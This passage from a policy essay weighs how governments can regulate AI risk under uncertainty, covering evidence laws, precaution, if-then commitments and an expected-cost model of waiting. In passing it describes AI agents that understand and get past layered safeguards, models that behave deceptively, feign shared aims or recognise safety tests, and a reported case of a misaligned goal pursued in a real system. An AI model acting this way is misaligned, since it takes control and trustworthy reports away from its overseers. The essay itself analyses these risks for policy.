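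By February 2025, most governments had achieved few of the goals. Casper and colleagues judged that the EU had fully met nine and partly met five. Brazil, China and South Korea had each fully met three. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each met one, by setting up an institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' records. The US count covers only federal measures. Laws in California and New York have since introduced requirements for large developers to report incidents and publish safety frameworks.

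A government can also help outsiders produce evidence. Researchers who study misuse often have to get around a model's safeguards, which many developers' terms of service forbid, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. The law could protect researchers who follow agreed rules and report faults responsibly. It could also set up a database for reports of AI incidents, as the United States has done for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points AI researchers agree on, asks policymakers to seek more transparency and reporting from frontier developers.

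The obvious objection is that these measures burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised many of them, and that a company registered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. Registration is a small burden, but outside risk assessments may require expensive trials or dangerous tests. A government would have to exempt small developers from these assessments or pay for them itself.

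Another objection is that disclosure leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their answer is a little too trusting, because a frightening incident can also persuade policymakers to pass a bad law. But keeping incidents secret is a poor defence against bad laws, especially once the press finds out.

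The greater weakness is that collecting evidence doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. A government could collect thousands of reports and still argue about each one. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how the new transparency laws will affect risks. If the danger is large and near, officials also need to know which protections to impose while they are still learning.

### Precaution where control is strong

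Societies have managed some dangerous technologies well despite knowing little about the risks. Parson, a professor of environmental law, looked for patterns in several decades of successes and failures, and found that strong control can make up for limited knowledge.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control | How well people have managed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mechanisms, even with new technology | Most air and water pollution | Good | Familiar rules, often late | Mostly well |
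| Complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Weak | Strong | Well |
| Extreme risks from scientific research | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Very weak | Very strong | Well, or luckily |
| Newly discovered mechanisms of harm | Damage to the ozone layer | Weak at first | Weak at first | Slowly |
| Risks that depend on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering | Weak | Weak | With difficulty |
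| Weakly defined technologies | Nanotechnology, AI | Weak | Weak | With difficulty |

Scientists can often understand the pollution from a new factory without understanding the factory itself, because it emits substances that chemists already know. They knew less about chlorofluorocarbons, which were thought harmless and were already in wide use when researchers discovered in the 1970s how they destroy ozone. Officials then had to deal with a disputed theory and an established industry at the same time.

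Nuclear engineers can't calculate every route to a meltdown, and serious accidents are too rare for them to learn much from, so they use several layers of protection. A few competent organisations run the plants, and almost nobody objects in principle to strict safety rules. Parson reports that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. At Chernobyl, the design was dangerous and the operators were reckless. That accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause an estimated 4,000 early deaths from cancer.

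Strict precaution can do harm even in nuclear power. Pollution from coal power killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010, more than three times the estimated death toll of Chernobyl. Safety rules may have caused deaths wherever they led a utility to keep burning coal instead of building a reactor. Parson accepts that the nuclear industry may have built in too much precaution, but considers the approach a success because it works without a full understanding of the risk.

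Scientists knew even less about the risks of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s some experts feared that altered organisms would spread catastrophically, but others disagreed. Researchers stopped the work while they assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules, and the catastrophe did not happen. They had strong control over the work because most of it was publicly funded and the scientific community was small. Parson admits that one could also read this as a successful gamble.

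Parson lists AI among the weakly defined technologies. A law on "AI" in general has this problem, since the word covers both chatbots and trading algorithms. But theories of AI risk describe more specific dangers, which resemble different rows of the table.

Biological misuse is close to a familiar kind of risk. A virus infects people in the same way whether or not a model helped design it, so officials can rely on existing measures such as checks on sales. Gradual disempowerment is one of the hardest risks to manage because it depends almost entirely on how people and institutions respond to AI.

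Loss of control during training looks more like nuclear power or recombinant DNA. Nobody understands the risk well, but a small number of companies train frontier models in large data centres, so regulatory control could be strong. Several sources of that control are missing, though. For example, frontier developers don't depend on research grants that an agency could withhold. Strict control also has powerful opponents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. But Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* notes that they did not agree to slow development, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to control it.

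Layers of protection may also work less well for AI. Suppose a reactor has three safeguards that fail independently, each once in a hundred times. All three then fail together once in a million times:

0.01³ = 0.000001

Now suppose that an AI agent understands the safeguards around it and finds a way past all three one time in a thousand. The combined protection is a thousand times worse, although each safeguard looks as good as before. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI questioned whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

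Parson concludes that when uncertainty is deep and the stakes are high, governments should be more willing to impose controls early, even if those controls may prove stricter than necessary. They must then be able to loosen or tighten the rules as they learn. He illustrates the risk of waiting with gene-editing kits, which sold for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists own one, officials can do little except hope. For AI, the comparable moment is when a dangerous model's weights are published.

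Parson's proposal would give technical agencies more power, including some say over which activities the rules cover. Agencies could adjust the rules faster, but voters and regulated companies would find it harder to challenge their decisions, as Parson acknowledges. The proposal also relies on expert judgement, which Friedman distrusts. An agency would need clear limits on its discretion, and one way to set them is to agree in advance on what evidence will lead to which action.

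### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a rule, set in advance, to take a specified action if there is a specified finding. Karnofsky (2024) developed the idea at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In his version, if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and delays deployment if necessary. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the aim as preparing for catastrophic risks without slowing technology unnecessarily.

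Transformer uses the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer could release such a model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the weights so securely that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. People can accept this rule whether they think the chance of such a model is 1% or 50%, because if the model never appears, the developer will only have had to write a plan and run regular tests.

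Many developers have adopted rules of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, has one of the clearer versions, described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company must reach the required level of safeguards before a model reaches the capability threshold. If it can't reach the level needed for deployment, it must restrict deployment. If it can't make the model secure enough, it must pause work on further capabilities.

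Whether work on safeguards starts before or after a warning sign matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose tests detect a warning sign six months before a model becomes dangerous, and protecting its weights from theft takes a year. A company that waits for the warning will be six months late unless it stops development, and a legislature would be even later. Transformer argues for passing a framework before any trigger occurs, because a law that takes another 24 months could arrive after the harm.

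A trigger also has to cover inconclusive tests. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it gives developers a reason to run better tests, since they can avoid the extra safeguards only if the results convincingly rule out the risk.

Commitments can fail if the people who made them change their minds. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that developers should pause now, as they would have promised then.

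But people may have had good reasons to revise those triggers. A model that deceives a researcher in an artificial test may be too weak to harm anyone, and keeping a promise written in 2020 could have paused AI development too early. However, a company under commercial pressure will find reasons to revise them, good or bad. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause as a sign that voluntary commitments may not last.

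A government could write the triggers itself, or require companies to write and follow their own. Transformer favors the second approach because nobody yet knows enough to set the details in law. California's SB 53 works roughly this way, though developers may amend their frameworks. A stronger version would require them to give notice of amendments and apply them only to future models, so that no company could change a trigger just as a model was about to reach it.

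Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, would rather see companies adopt imperfect rules early and improve them, as they do with their products, than wait for mature ones. This makes sense for a company's own framework, but legislatures revise laws much more slowly. A law should therefore require companies to have triggers and let an agency set the numbers.

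### Acting now or waiting

An invented example shows when waiting for evidence is worth the risk. Suppose a danger may or may not be real, and *p* is the probability that it is. If it is real and nobody acts, it causes a loss of 100. Acting now costs 10 and cuts the loss to 20. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, but late action also costs 10 and cuts the loss only to 60. The expected costs are

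never acting = 100*p*

acting now = 10 + 20*p*

waiting = (10 + 60)*p* = 70*p*

Acting now beats never acting if *p* is above 12.5%. It beats waiting only if *p* is above 20%, because a government that waits saves the 10 if the danger turns out not to exist. If *p* is 15%, the expected cost is 13 for acting now, 15 for never acting and 10.5 for waiting. An advocate could then truthfully say that the law is worth its cost, even though officials would do better to wait.

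The result depends heavily on how well late action works. If *L* is the loss that remains after late action, acting now beats waiting when

*p* > 10 / (*L* − 10)

| Loss remaining after late action | Acting now beats waiting if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 20, the same as after early action | 100%, so never |
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 20% |
| 80 | 14% |

If late action works as well as early action, a government loses nothing by waiting to learn more. This is roughly true of a fault that developers can correct for every user overnight. It is far from true of published model weights, or of an industry that has become too powerful to regulate.

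A government can also prepare. Suppose reporting duties and an agreed if-then plan together cost 1 and let officials act sooner once the evidence comes, which cuts the remaining loss from 60 to 40. The expected cost is then 1 + 50*p*.

| Probability that the danger is real | Never act | Wait | Prepare | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 2.8 | 3 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
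| 40% | 40 | 28 | 21 | 18 |

With these figures, preparing is the best choice for any probability between 5% and 30%, so officials who can't agree on a precise estimate could still agree to prepare.

### What divides the four answers

People who would wait and people who would act now often disagree about whether the evidence will arrive in time. In the example, waiting always reveals the truth before it is too late. If it does so only half the time, and otherwise a real danger causes the full loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 85*p*, and acting now becomes better once *p* exceeds about 15% instead of 20%.

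Recent experience supports both sides. In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September, Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together over the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The two statements are compatible because they use different definitions of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues meant a situation with no clear way to regain control, while the panel meant any situation in which people can't reliably direct or stop a system. Still, the evidence changed a great deal within seven months.

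The attack on Hugging Face gave a warning without killing anyone, but it did not lead to an agreement to slow AI development. Governments can therefore fail to use evidence even when it arrives in time. Evidence may also become harder to get as more models recognise safety tests.

The positions also differ on whether harm or regulation is harder to reverse. Suppose legislators can't repeal a mistaken rule, and its cost grows to 30 if the danger proves unreal. The expected cost of acting now is then

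*p*(10 + 20) + (1 − *p*) × 30 = 30

whatever the value of *p*, and acting now beats waiting only above 43%. Anyone who thinks regulation tends to be permanent therefore has good reason to ask for more evidence first.

AI rules have not been very durable so far, at least in the United States, where one president revoked another's executive order and New York rewrote its law within months. The EU's compute threshold has stayed the same despite calls to change it, which gives the sceptics some support. Legislators can limit the harm from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it, but they have no comparable way to end a pandemic.

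When the evidence doesn't settle whether to act, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose experts put *p* anywhere between 10% and 40%. Neither side can then prove its case, so the government waits if supporters of a restriction must show that *p* is above 20%, and acts if opponents must show that it is below 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on whoever wants to coerce, which is most convincing for highly coercive measures such as a ban on training. A reporting duty restricts developers much less, and in this example it is worth having at any value of *p* in the experts' range.

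The burden could also shift with the kind of danger. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with alarming test results is asking everyone else to accept a risk that nobody can later undo, so it is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence first. The hardest case is a danger that gives no usable warning. Reports and triggers don't help there, and waiting amounts to never acting, so in the example a government should act once it believes *p* is above 12.5%.
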